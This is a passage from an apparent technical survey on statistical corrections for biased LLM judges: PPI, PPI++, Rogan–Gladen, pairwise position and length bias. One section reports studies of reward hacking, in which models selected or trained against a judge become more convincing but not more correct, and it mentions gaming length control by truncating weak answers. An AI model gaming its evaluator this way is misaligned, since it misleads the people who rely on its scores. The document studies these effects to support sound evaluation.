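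Mixing these up can cause very large errors. If the calibration set for the lenient judge is half good and half bad, the human average on it is 50% and the judge's average is 85.5%. On the new items, of which 92.5% are good, the judge passes 94.4%. PPI adds the 8.9-point difference between the judge's two averages to the human average and gives 58.9%. PPI++ does even worse, at about 54%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the true share, 92.5%. In simulations, Lee and colleagues also found that only the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed unbiased when the share of good items differed between the two sets.

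### Which method makes the best use of labels

If the labels come from a random sample, PPI++ is the better choice. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that in large samples, PPI++ with the best weight has the smallest variance that any standard method can reach for pass/fail verdicts. Plain PPI has a larger variance, and the Rogan–Gladen correction has the largest of the three.

Their formulas give the following margins of error for 200 random labels and unlimited verdicts when 92.5% of items are good. The second judge is the one that erred evenly in the earlier example of 1,000 items.

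| Method | Lenient judge (q1 96%, q0 25%) | Evenly erring judge (both 90.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±3.7 points | ±3.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.5 | ±2.9 |
| PPI | ±4.2 | ±4.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±14.7 | ±4.9 |

Only PPI++ improves on ignoring the judge. The amount it can gain depends on the correlation ρ between verdicts and human labels:

ρ² = J² × θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)]

With unlimited judge verdicts, each human label is equivalent to 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone. This factor is 1.06 for the lenient judge, so 200 labels are equivalent to 212. The factor is 1.54 for the evenly erring judge, which is equally accurate on these items, so the same 200 labels are equivalent to 309.

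Lee and colleagues calculated when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats using the same number of labels directly. If a judge's error rates are equal, the correction can do better only when the judge is right more than 85.4% of the time on both good and bad items. For the evenly erring judge, which is accurate enough, the correction does better only if the true rate is between about 15% and 85%. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons. In tests of whether a system is good enough to release, Feng and colleagues similarly found that PPI-based methods generally beat those based on the judge's error rates, except with very accurate judges.

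Chen, Lu and colleagues also used real votes from Chatbot Arena that compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models. Their judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had a J of only 0.14 to 0.46. When a tenth of the votes served as human labels, the 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide for the Rogan–Gladen correction, 35 to 44 for PPI, and 27 to 30 for PPI++. By the usual formula, the 40 to 50 human labels in each trial would alone have given an interval about 25 points wide, so the judges added little here.

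With very few human labels, PPI++ can do worse than using those labels alone, because it has to estimate λ from the same small sample. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that for normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. The lenient judge's correlation is 0.24, so by this rough guide it needs at least 20 labels.

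Using the same labels to choose λ and to estimate the average also biases the result and can make the interval too narrow. The remedy is to split the labels in half, choose λ on one half and estimate the average on the other, then swap the halves and average the two results. This raises the threshold for normal data to 1/√(n/2 − 2), so the lenient judge needs about 39 labels. In an example with pass/fail labels, Mani and colleagues found that with 20 labels no method was best across the plausible range of judges, but with 50 labels PPI++ was.

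### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

Jain and colleagues tested whether error rates measured on some models can correct the scores of another. They used 366 incorrect Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on each program, and the same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid.

People checked all the feedback from six of the models. Labeling the feedback from five of them took about 200 hours, and the labels for the sixth came from an earlier study. Feedback counted as invalid if it was wrong or referred to code that didn't exist. Most of the judges were more lenient than the lenient judge in the earlier examples, with a q1 above 96% and a q0 below 25%. All 14 judges correctly labeled the same 58% of the valid items but only 2% of the invalid ones, and about a quarter of the invalid items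 were missed by all 14.

The largest error by a single judge was 17.6 percentage points, for Qwen Coder Plus. The model's feedback was valid 92.8% of the time, and the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. The largest error was therefore an underestimate, although the study's main finding is that judges are too lenient.

To correct the scores, Jain and colleagues fitted the judged-rate formula to all pairs of models and judges at once. The share of model i's feedback that judge j passes should be:

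θi × q1j + (1 − θi) × (1 − q0j)

There are 196 such shares and 42 unknowns: a true rate for each model, and a q1 and a q0 for each judge. The program fits the unknowns to the observed shares, with a penalty for departing from the rates that people measured. The penalty is heaviest for q0, at ten times the weight for q1.

Each test hid the human labels for some or all of the six models and predicted those models' true rates. With no labeled models, the largest error averaged 15.8 points, because the fit tended to reproduce the judges' leniency. One labeled model reduced the error to about that of the best voting scheme. With five, the error was 1.2 points.

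Part of this improvement comes from the design of the test. With no labeled models, the reported error is the largest of six, but with five labeled, only one model is left to predict. The six true rates were also similar, with five of them between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing that the hidden model matches the average of the other five, without using a judge, would be off by 2.3 points on average. Using the judges' verdicts roughly halves that error, a useful gain but a much smaller one than the fall from 17.6 to 1.2.

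The method also assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every model. Fiedler found that even moderate departures from this assumption can distort estimates, especially in comparisons between models.

### When the error rates are known only within a range

A tester may have too few labels to measure q1 and q0 well but enough to rule out extreme values. Shen and colleagues use this information in a method called constrained maximum likelihood. It looks for the values of θ, q1 and q0 that make the data most probable:

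- A human-labeled item can be good and passed, with probability θ × q1, or good and failed, with probability θ × (1 − q1).
- It can also be bad and passed, with probability (1 − θ) × (1 − q0), or bad and failed, with probability (1 − θ) × q0.
- An item with only a verdict passes with probability p, given by the usual formula.

Without limits on q1 and q0, this method is as accurate as PPI++ in large samples. The constrained version restricts q1 and q0 to a set range, which stops a few unrepresentative labels from pulling the estimate towards values implausible for the judge.

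Without human labels, limits on q1 and q0 only narrow the true rate to a range, because every rate in that range fits the verdicts equally well.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on classifying toxic comments and detecting unsafe chatbot answers. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly the reduction that 10% more human labels would give. A version that sorted items into groups by the judge's confidence and set a separate range for each group reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

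More data won't remove the bias caused by a range that is too tight, so the unconstrained method performs better once labels are plentiful. When failures are rare, a mistake about how often the judge wrongly fails good items distorts the estimate most, as in the Rogan–Gladen correction.

### A judge no better than the model saves at most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that for pass/fail verdicts, no unbiased method has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight, so the gain can't exceed 1/(1 − ρ²). They also prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers. In that case, the correction can at most double the effective number of human labels, however many verdicts the judge provides.

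For example, suppose a model answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge gives 990 correct verdicts. The judge is most useful if it catches all 10 wrong answers. Its 10 errors are then all correct answers that it marks as wrong, so half of the 20 answers it flags are correct. In that case, ρ² is 0.495 and each human label is worth 1.98 labels used without the judge. The gain is smaller if the judge misses some of the wrong answers.

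The actual savings in human labels are often well below the limit. Dorner and colleagues used strong models as judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench. The savings exceeded a factor of two only when strong judges graded a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's confidence instead of a simple pass or fail increased the savings, but they stayed below a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

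The limit matters most for new models, which may be better than any available judge. It doesn't apply if checking an answer is much easier than producing one, because the judge can then be more accurate than the model. If the judge makes half as many errors as the model, the limit for PPI rises from two to four.

The theorem also assumes the tester has to learn the judge's error rates from the labels in the sample. If q1 and q0 are already known exactly, extra verdicts keep adding information. By Shen and colleagues' formulas, 200 labels and 10,000 verdicts from the lenient judge would then be worth about 780 labels instead of 212. Large savings therefore depend on having error rates that were measured elsewhere and are right for the new items.

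### Choosing between a correction, a bound and human labels alone

The choice of method depends mostly on where the human labels come from. If people can label a random sample of the items in question, the average of those labels is a valid estimate, and PPI++ can make it more precise once there are about 50 labels. Whether the added precision is worth the extra work depends on ρ². With 400 labels and a true rate of 92.5%, using the lenient judge narrows the margin of error from ±2.6 to ±2.5 points, while using the evenly erring judge narrows it to ±2.1. For a single estimate with a judge like the lenient one, reporting the human average alone is simpler.

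If the only labels come from an older or deliberately balanced set, PPI is ruled out and the Rogan–Gladen correction is the natural choice. There must be good reason to believe that q1 and q0 carry over to the new data, such as the same judge, prompt and kinds of failure. J must also be large enough to give a useful interval. Halving J doubles the effect of any error in the judged rate, so a judge with a J of 0.2 needs a very large calibration set.

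A bound is the better choice when the tester can justify minimum values for q1 and q0 but not exact ones. In the earlier example, with 200 calibration items of each kind, the lenient judge's verdicts gave a bound of 74% to 100%, while the correction gave 82% to 100%. The bound is only 8 points wider, and it still holds if the judge does better on the new items than it did in testing.

If the judge might do worse on the new items, neither the correction nor the bound is safe, and only fresh human labels can show whether they still hold. Even a small random sample can expose a large error. Suppose the corrected average puts the share of good items at 95%, with a margin of 2 points, but people find that 8 of 50 randomly chosen items are bad. Those labels alone give an interval of 71% to 92% for the share of good items. The judge's error rates are probably different on the new items, and the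 50 labels are a better guide than the corrected average.

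## Comparing two systems with the same biased judge

A judge that is too lenient can still show which of two systems is better if it raises both scores equally. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), which compares ways of looking up documents before answering a question, pairs scores by question so that "any residual judge noise cancels across configurations being compared". Pairing reduces chance variation, but it can't remove a bias that is stronger for one configuration than for another. In another test in the same paper, close rankings depended on the judging method, while larger differences persisted across methods.

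### When the judge treats both systems alike

If a judge has the same q1 and q0 for systems A and B, subtracting one judged rate from the other leaves:

pA − pB = J × (θA − θB)

The better system still scores higher as long as J is above 0, but the gap shrinks. With the lenient judge from the earlier examples, whose J is 0.21, a true gap of 5 points appears as about 1 point.

A smaller gap takes far more items to detect. If the true rates are 90% and 95%, a perfect grader needs about 430 items per system for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, while the lenient judge needs about 7,500.

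Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, prove that pass/fail verdicts with constant error rates rank two systems correctly even if the rates are unknown. The proof doesn't extend to scales with three or more levels. Suppose a judge's scores average 1 for answers that deserve a 1, 2.8 for answers that deserve a 2, and 3 for answers that deserve a 3. If all of system A's answers deserve a 2, its judged average is 2.8. If 40% of system B's answers deserve a 1 and 60% deserve a 3, its judged average is 2.2. B is better, with a true average of 2.2 against A's 2.0, but the judge ranks A well ahead.

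If judges always treated systems alike, different judges would also rank them in the same order, apart from chance. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, using five judges and 4,000 human votes on pairs of answers from nine chatbots. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of chatbots as the voters did, but GPT-6 Luna ordered only 21 that way. With only nine chatbots, the rankings alone can't show whether such disagreements are systematic. However, Luna also favored Anthropic's chatbots much more than the voters did, and a bias like that doesn't cancel when those chatbots are compared with other companies'.

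How much the choice of judge matters depends on the benchmark. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), three different models took first place on MT-Bench depending on which of five judges graded them, while on MindEval four of the five judges ranked the models in the same order. Treating each judge's leniency as a fixed offset worked better in *GIM* (2026). After that adjustment, a single run with any one of its five judges placed a model within three ranks of its position under all five.

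*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) separates the part of a bias that cancels from the part that doesn't. In its model of pairwise verdicts, the log-odds that a judge prefers A to B are:

ability of A − ability of B + position effect + (affinity for A − affinity for B)

When the same judge scores two systems, its general severity cancels out of the difference between their scores, but any extra leniency toward one of them remains. This leniency can be large. In *K-Bench* (2026), one judge's extra leniency toward itself was about twice the gap between the top two models.

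### When the error rates differ

Suppose a judge passes 95% of good items from either system, but catches only 40% of A's bad items and 60% of B's, perhaps because A's failures look more convincing. B is truly better by 5 points. For every 100 items from each system, the judge gives these results:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Good items | 70 | 75 |
| Good items passed | 66.5 | 71.25 |
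| Bad items passed | 18 | 10 |
| Judged rate | 84.5% | 81.25% |

B gains 4.75 points from its extra good items, but A gains 8 from its extra wrong passes, so A appears better by 3.25 points. The order reverses once the judge's q0 for A drops below about 51%, so a 9-point difference in q0 is enough.

In general, the judged gap has one part that reflects quality and another that reflects differential error:

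pA − pB = JB × (θA − θB) + [θA × (q1A − q1B) − (1 − θA) × (q0A − q0B)]

In the example, the quality part is −2.75 points and the mismatch (the part in square brackets) is +6 points. As with a single corrected rate, q1 matters more than q0 when most items are good.

### Why a shared correction magnifies the mismatch

The correction from the previous section would remove this error if people measured q1 and q0 separately for each system. Because labels are expensive, people may instead measure them on one system and reuse them for the other, which assumes that q1 and q0 are the same for both. Lee and colleagues give a reason for this assumption: evaluators commonly use the same judge and prompt for both sets of items.

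If the labels come from B alone, the corrected rates are 80.9% for A and 75% for B. The correction has turned A's false lead of 3.25 points into one of 5.9. Fiedler shows why. With shared error rates, q0 cancels and the corrected gap is simply the judged gap divided by J:

(pA − pB) / JB = (θA − θB) + mismatch / JB

Dividing by J restores the true gap to its full size but magnifies the mismatch by the same factor. When J is above 0, the division also can't change the sign of the comparison, so if the uncorrected comparison favors the wrong system, a shared correction won't fix it.

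Switching to PPI++ with shared labels doesn't help. Fiedler proves that its weight λ would have to equal 1/J to give the right gap between the systems, and PPI++ would then become the Rogan–Gladen correction. PPI++ avoids the problem only when each system has its own labels.

The confidence interval gives no warning either. The standard error of the shared correction is:

√[v / (n × J²) + (pA − pB)² × (q0(1 − q0)/m0 + q1(1 − q1)/m1) / J⁴]

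Here v is the variance of the difference between the two systems' verdicts on the same question, n is the number of questions, and m0 and m1 are the calibration counts, as before. The formula has no term for a mismatch. If the judge grades 2,000 items from each system independently and the calibration set has 200 items of each kind, the interval for A's lead is 1.6 to 10.2 points, even though B is better by 5 points.

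Fiedler simulated a true gap of 5 points to see how much mismatch does harm. The judge's q1 and q0 were equal, and its J was 0.3 for the worse system. When J is also 0.3 for the better system, raw verdicts already understate the gap. As J for the better system rose, the shared correction became more biased. By J = 0.6, the correction was further from the truth than the raw verdicts, and its intervals contained the true gap less often.

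When J differed by just 0.05 between the two systems, the shared correction's intervals missed the true gap too often at moderate values of J, and even more often at low ones. Correcting each system's score with the judge's error rates on that system removed much of the bias but could produce very wide intervals. PPI++ with separate labels for each system stayed close to the intended 95% coverage throughout.

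### Two models on four subjects

Fiedler also compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether that reasoning led to the correct answer. The true labels came from the answer key. A random third of the questions was used for calibration and the rest for testing.

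The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points. The shared correction uses labels for Qwen only, while PPI++ splits the same number of labels between the two models.

| Subject and judge | True gap | Raw verdicts | Shared correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
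| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Law, Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Law, Gemma 4 | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | +1.0 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +5.5 |

In all eight rows, the shared correction gives a larger gap than the raw verdicts, in the same direction. In biology, the 95% intervals for both the corrected and raw gaps lie entirely on the wrong side of zero for both judges.

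The biology error comes mostly from the difference in sensitivity (q1). Both judges passed only about 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers but 98% to 99% of Qwen's. Mistral Large's q0 differed by only 5 points between the two models. In the mismatch formula, the difference in q1 alone lowers Gemma 3's corrected score by about 49 points. A tester who checked only whether the judge was equally lenient toward both models' wrong answers would have missed most of the error.

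PPI++ found the right sign in biology but overstated the lead by about 9 or 10 points. One likely reason is that the calibration sample was unrepresentative. Mistral Large's J for Gemma 3 was only 0.09, so the best weight on its verdicts is about 0.08, and Gemma 3's estimate depends almost entirely on the labeled questions. Both judges used the same calibration questions, which would explain why their estimates of the lead are too high by a similar amount. Correcting each model separately with the Rogan–Gladen formula gave intervals at least about 100 points wide.

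Fiedler recommends checking J for each system and the difference between them, ΔJ, with a confidence interval. In biology, ΔJ was clearly different from zero for both judges, which was a useful warning. In mathematics, J was between 0.40 and 0.67 and both intervals for ΔJ included zero. Yet the raw verdicts and the shared correction confidently favored Qwen when the two systems were tied.

ΔJ can miss a mismatch because it combines q1 and q0. If a judge has a q1 of 95% and a q0 of 60% for one system, and a q1 of 80% and a q0 of 75% for another, J is 0.55 for both. But if the two systems were equally good, the judge would score the first 15 points higher. In mathematics, Mistral Large's q1 was 6 points lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen. The interval for ΔJ included zero, but the interval for the q1 difference (2 to 10 points) did not, so comparing q1 and q0 separately would have revealed the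 mismatch.

Biases do sometimes cancel, which is why the raw gaps in law and engineering were accurate. Mistral Large overstated both models' accuracy in law by about 39 points, and Gemma 4 understated both in engineering by about 15. But swapping the judges made the error in the gap much larger in both subjects, so nobody could have relied on this cancellation without the answer key.

### Agents whose runs are harder to judge

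A judge's error rates can differ between systems even if it doesn't know which system it is grading. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) studies AI agents, whose work is a sequence of actions called a trajectory. If a judge makes more mistakes on some trajectories than others, and two agents produce different trajectories, its average error rate can differ between them.

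Suppose a judge passes 85% of successful runs if they are short but only 35% if they are long, and fails 90% of unsuccessful runs of any length. Agent A succeeds on 50% of tasks, and 90% of its successes are short. Agent B succeeds on 60%, but only 40% of its successes are short. The judge therefore passes 80% of A's successes but only 55% of B's (q1), which gives judged success rates of 45% for A and 37% for B. B scores 8 points lower even though it succeeds more often, because more of its successes are long.

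Differences of this size may occur in practice. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of web agents' runs with expert labels. Three judges passed 84% to 88% of successful runs in the shortest third but 18% to 48% in the group of long runs, which included runs cut off at a limit. Correcting each agent's score with error rates measured on the other agents left errors ranging from −18.6 to +9.7 points. Ameur and colleagues didn't rerun that analysis, and they don't claim that length alone caused the drop.

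In a simulated benchmark of four agents, the correction was wrong by up to 24.5 points and never recovered the full ranking in 250 attempts. Small samples can't explain these errors, because the correction used exact average error rates from the calibration runs.

Measuring error rates separately for each kind of trajectory takes many labels. With 48 kinds, defined by length, task and tool use, 600 calibration labels gave adequate data for only 21% of the runs under test. The average error was 19 points with 600 labels and still about 8 points with 4,800.

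Ameur and colleagues instead recommend having people check a random sample of each agent's runs. Their estimate averages the following quantity over all of the agent's runs:

m + (R / φ) × (Y − m)

Here m is the predicted probability that the run succeeded, based on the verdict and the trajectory. R is 1 if a person checked the run and 0 otherwise, φ is the known probability of checking it, and Y is the person's label. If people check 12% of runs, each checked run counts about 8.3 times, to also represent runs they didn't check. As long as the prediction for a run doesn't use its own label, poor predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

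The average error in the 48-kind test was about 2 points when 12% of runs were checked. In the four-agent test, random checks kept the bias below 0.3 points. Both tests use simulated verdicts and assume perfect human labels, so they are stronger evidence for the method's logic than for how well it would work on live agents.

### Choosing or training outputs to please the judge

Differential error is especially likely when one system has used the judge to choose its outputs. Suppose half of a system's answers are good, and it makes up to four independent attempts at each question, keeping the first that the lenient judge passes. Nearly 100% of its final answers pass, but only 56% are good. Selection improves the answers slightly but reduces q0, the share of bad answers the judge rejects, from 25% to about 0.1%, because the judge has already passed almost every bad answer that remains. A system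 that makes one attempt and is right 60% of the time is better, but the same judge passes only 87.6% of its answers.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found this effect with real programs. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 coding problems and judged them. With one solution per problem, the judged pass rate was 20 percentage points above the share that passed hidden tests. When the judge chose the best of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

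Training against a judge can have the same result, because the reward includes the judge's biases as well as true quality (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy collapsed during very long training while the judge's reward kept rising.

Zhou measured how training changed a judge's error rates. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics questions in a format that suppressed its reasoning, judged its own answers, and trained on those verdicts. Its judged rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. The original judge's q0 fell from 35% to 9%, and its J from 0.31 to 0.06. Anyone comparing the model before and after training by judged rate alone would have seen a false gain of 22 points. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, this inflation didn't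 appear.

Changing the judge gave only partial protection. Llama 3.1 8B, which had played no part in the training, passed 48% of the model's wrong answers before training and 57% after. The rate for Gemma 3 12B rose from 76% to 92%.

The gap between the judged and true rates was much smaller when the model was usually right, because a judge can wrongly pass only incorrect answers. For a model that could reason at length and was about 84% accurate before training, the judged rate ended up only about 9 points above the true one. When Gemma 3 12B was both model and judge, training inflated the verdicts in three of five runs but not in the other two.

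Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found that much of the effect can disappear on new questions. They trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". On the training questions, a judge rewarded its own student's wrong answers 34 points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. The students had mostly memorized particular wrong answers. Habits of form did carry over to new questions, where models trained with a grader that rewarded long answers gave longer answers in all eight runs.

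Zhou's scores were inflated on new questions too, so the two studies differ in how far the effect spreads. A likely explanation is that a model has more opportunity to learn a generally convincing style when it writes out its reasoning than when it states a short fact. Using new questions is therefore a useful precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge's old error rates still apply.

When developers keep the version that scored best, its score also tends to be too high by luck, even if every grade is correct. If four versions each have a true accuracy of 70% and take separate 16-item tests, the best score will be about 12 points too high on average. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better. The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 test items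 and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. Testing the original and final versions on 64 new items removed the average bias in the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. New items don't remove the judge's bias toward outputs that were selected for their high scores from that judge.

### Checks before calling one system better

A tester should first find out whether either system was trained or selected using the judge or a similar one. If so, the raw gap between the systems' judge scores isn't good evidence of an improvement, and the tester needs human labels on new items from both systems.

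If not, the next step is to calculate how much differential error could explain the gap. If two systems are equally good, a judged gap of G could come from a difference of G/θ in q1 alone or G/(1 − θ) in q0 alone. With a true rate near 72%, a difference of only 4.5 points in q1 or about 12 in q0 would produce a gap of 3.25 points. In Fiedler's biology test, a difference of about 17 points in q1 would have been enough to produce the 12.7-point raw gap, and the actual difference was 24 points.

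To rule out such a mismatch, people have to label outputs from both systems. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a q0 of 40% and one of 60% requires about 95 bad items per system. In the earlier example of A and B, that means labeling about 310 random items from A and 380 from B. With that many human labels, the tester could estimate the true gap to within about 7 points without the judge, so sharing a calibration set saves little labeling unless the tester can reuse it for many later comparisons.

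Those labels are also the best basis for comparing the two systems, with a separate PPI++ estimate for each. Both systems should answer the same questions, and the confidence interval for the difference between the estimates should account for that pairing. If the interval includes zero, the data don't show which system is better.

Related tasks can make the interval too narrow. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 40 software projects with ten tasks each. Treating all the tasks as independent produced a false difference in 19% of trials, while grouping them by project reduced this to 3.5%. Stopping as soon as an interval looks decisive is also risky. When they recalculated ordinary 95% intervals after every run, every interval contained the true rate in only about 54% of simulations.

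When there are no human labels, people often repeat the comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this on the 23 pairs of chatbots for which human votes showed a clear preference. Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked the preferred chatbot in 22 pairs and got the same pair wrong, so requiring them to agree didn't remove the mistake. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on only seven. Requiring Haiku and Luna to agree removed most of Luna's mistakes, but gave a conclusion for only eight pairs, seven of them correct. Without the human votes, a tester couldn't have known which judges to trust.

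## Allowing for order, length and family preference in pairwise verdicts

When a judge compares two systems' answers directly, a tester can observe the effects of order, length and family preference without human labels, but order is much easier to allow for than the other two.

### Asking in both orders

Let u be the judge's preference for answer A over answer B, in log-odds, when position plays no part, and let b be the pull of the first position. The log-odds that the judge picks A are then:

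- u + b if A comes first
- u − b if A comes second

If u is 0.4, a judge without position bias picks A 60% of the time. A judge with b at 1.5 picks A 87% of the time when A comes first and 25% when A comes second. A tester who used only one order would report either that A wins easily or that it loses badly.

Asking in both orders and averaging gives 56%. This average is above 50% exactly when u is positive, because that is when A wins more often in first place (87% here) than B does (75%). But it understates A's lead, and a stronger position bias makes the measured lead even smaller. With b at 3, the average would be 52%. Two judges with the same underlying preference can therefore produce quite different win rates.

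Averaging the log-odds instead of the rates undoes the shrinkage. Rates of 87% and 25% are log-odds of 1.9 and −1.1. Their average is 0.4, which converts back to a rate of 60%. Half the difference between the two log-odds, 1.5, is b. These results are exact only if u and b are the same for every pair of answers, and approximate otherwise.

### Verdicts that survive the swap and verdicts that flip

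Many testers count a win only if the judge picks the same answer in both orders, and otherwise record a tie, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* does. In the example, if the two verdicts are independent, the judge picks A both times in 21.7% of trials, B both times in 9.8%, and one of each in the other 68.5%. Counting each tie as half a win gives A 56% again, so this rule doesn't remove the shrinkage.

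Leaving out the flips instead overstates the preference for A, which wins 69% of the verdicts that stay the same after the swap, compared with the true 60%. The log-odds of "A twice" against "B twice" are (u + b) + (u − b) = 2u, so the position bias b cancels but the preference u counts double. Halving the log-odds gives u.

The same arithmetic gives the weight of a verdict on one pair. If u is 0.4 when A is better and −0.4 when B is, a verdict for A supports A by only 1.16 to 1 when A is in the favored first position, but by 1.92 to 1 when A is second. If the judge picks A in both orders, the two verdicts together support A by 2.23 to 1.

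A judge that picks the first answer in both orders gives evidence of 1.16 to 1 for A and then 1.16 to 1 for B, which cancel. A flip like this is therefore no evidence about which answer is better, but it is some evidence that they are close. With a position bias b of 1.5, the judge flips 70% of the time if it has no preference and 19% of the time if its preference u is 3. A strong enough position bias can still hide a clear preference. With b at 3, a judge that would otherwise pick A 82% of the time flips on 81% of trials.

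A verdict that stays the same when the two answers swap positions is much harder to explain by position. It could still come from length or family preference, because swapping doesn't change an answer's length or author.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) uses the flip rate to diagnose position bias. Judges from four families of open-weight models compared answers from those same families, giving 9,312 verdicts in all, and 55.4% of the pairs flipped. Chance alone can't explain that rate, because a judge that picks its favorite with probability p in either order flips with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%.

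If a judge ignores content and picks the first answer with probability q, swapping the answers flips its verdict with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is never less than 50%. Gemma 2's verdicts flipped on 78.8% of pairs, which by this formula means it picked the first answer about 88% of the time. Llama 3.1 (47.3%) and Qwen 2.5 (42.1%) were below 50%, so their flips could come from chance, a milder position bias or both.

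### When order matters more for some answers

The same judge's position bias can differ from one set of answers to the next. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five language models wrote descriptions of products, scientific papers and films. The same models then chose between each description and one written by a person, in both orders. Across the 27 runs with position records, the share of choices that went to the first description ranged from 11% to 92%. In two runs on the same day with the same film descriptions, GPT-3.5 chose the first description 11% of the time in one and 49% in the other.

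These differences can create a false preference even when a tester shows each pair in both orders. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions about 20 percentage points less often than the other models chose them, which looks like a bias against its own writing. But order decided 72% of Llama's choices on those descriptions, compared with 26% of the other models' choices, and this pulled Llama's rate much further toward 50% than theirs. Among items where the judge made the same choice in both orders, Llama chose its own descriptions 2 points more often than the others did.

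However, dropping pairs whose verdicts flip when the order is swapped can distort the estimate of family preference. When Awuni and colleagues kept only the pairs with consistent verdicts, their estimate rose from 6.7 points to 21.1. Removing the 55.4% of pairs that counted as ties would by itself raise it to about 15 points. The rest of the increase comes from a change in the mix of judges, since Qwen gave many more consistent verdicts than Gemma. Żatuchin recommends keeping all the data, recording the position for every verdict and including it in the statistical model.

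### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

A tester can't swap two answers' lengths as easily as their positions, so the usual approach is to estimate what the judge would have preferred if the lengths had been equal. The best-known example is a correction to AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with fixed baseline answers, also from GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed how easily length could change the scores. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition, but it scored 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible and 22.9% when told to be concise.

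Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts on each model:

log-odds of a win = model effect + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction effect

The model effect is the model's general advantage over the baseline. The instruction effect allows for some instructions being harder than others. In the middle term, φ is the strength of the length effect, and tanh flattens out, so an answer that is already much longer than the other gains little from extra length. The length-adjusted win rate is the fitted regression's predicted chance of a win with the length difference set to zero, averaged over all the instructions.

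This narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for this increase was borderline (p = 0.07).

### When extra length carries real content

The regression assumes that length shouldn't affect the verdict, so it removes the effect of everything that varies with length, including useful content. Suppose model A's longer answers add 0.4 to its log-odds of winning and its other strengths add 0.2. Its raw win rate is 65%, and its length-controlled rate is 55%. If half of the length effect comes from useful detail that a fair judge would reward, the right figure is 60%, and the correction has turned a 5-point overestimate into a 5-point underestimate.

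The tester needs human verdicts on the same pairs to estimate how much of the 0.4 length effect is deserved. If those verdicts give a length effect of 0.2, the tester should subtract only the other 0.2. This assumes that people value length correctly, which is doubtful. Dubois and colleagues recall that AlpacaEval originally had no length control because people showed a similar length bias on the data its developers analyzed.

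The regression can also wrongly attribute a model's losses to length when the cause is a lack of ability. This could happen if the model writes very short answers to questions it can't handle, and the correction would then discount those losses. A developer could exploit this by cutting off the model's worst answers. To prevent that, Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on φ, so that the regression attributes poor performance to the model first and to length second.

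### What later tests of length control found

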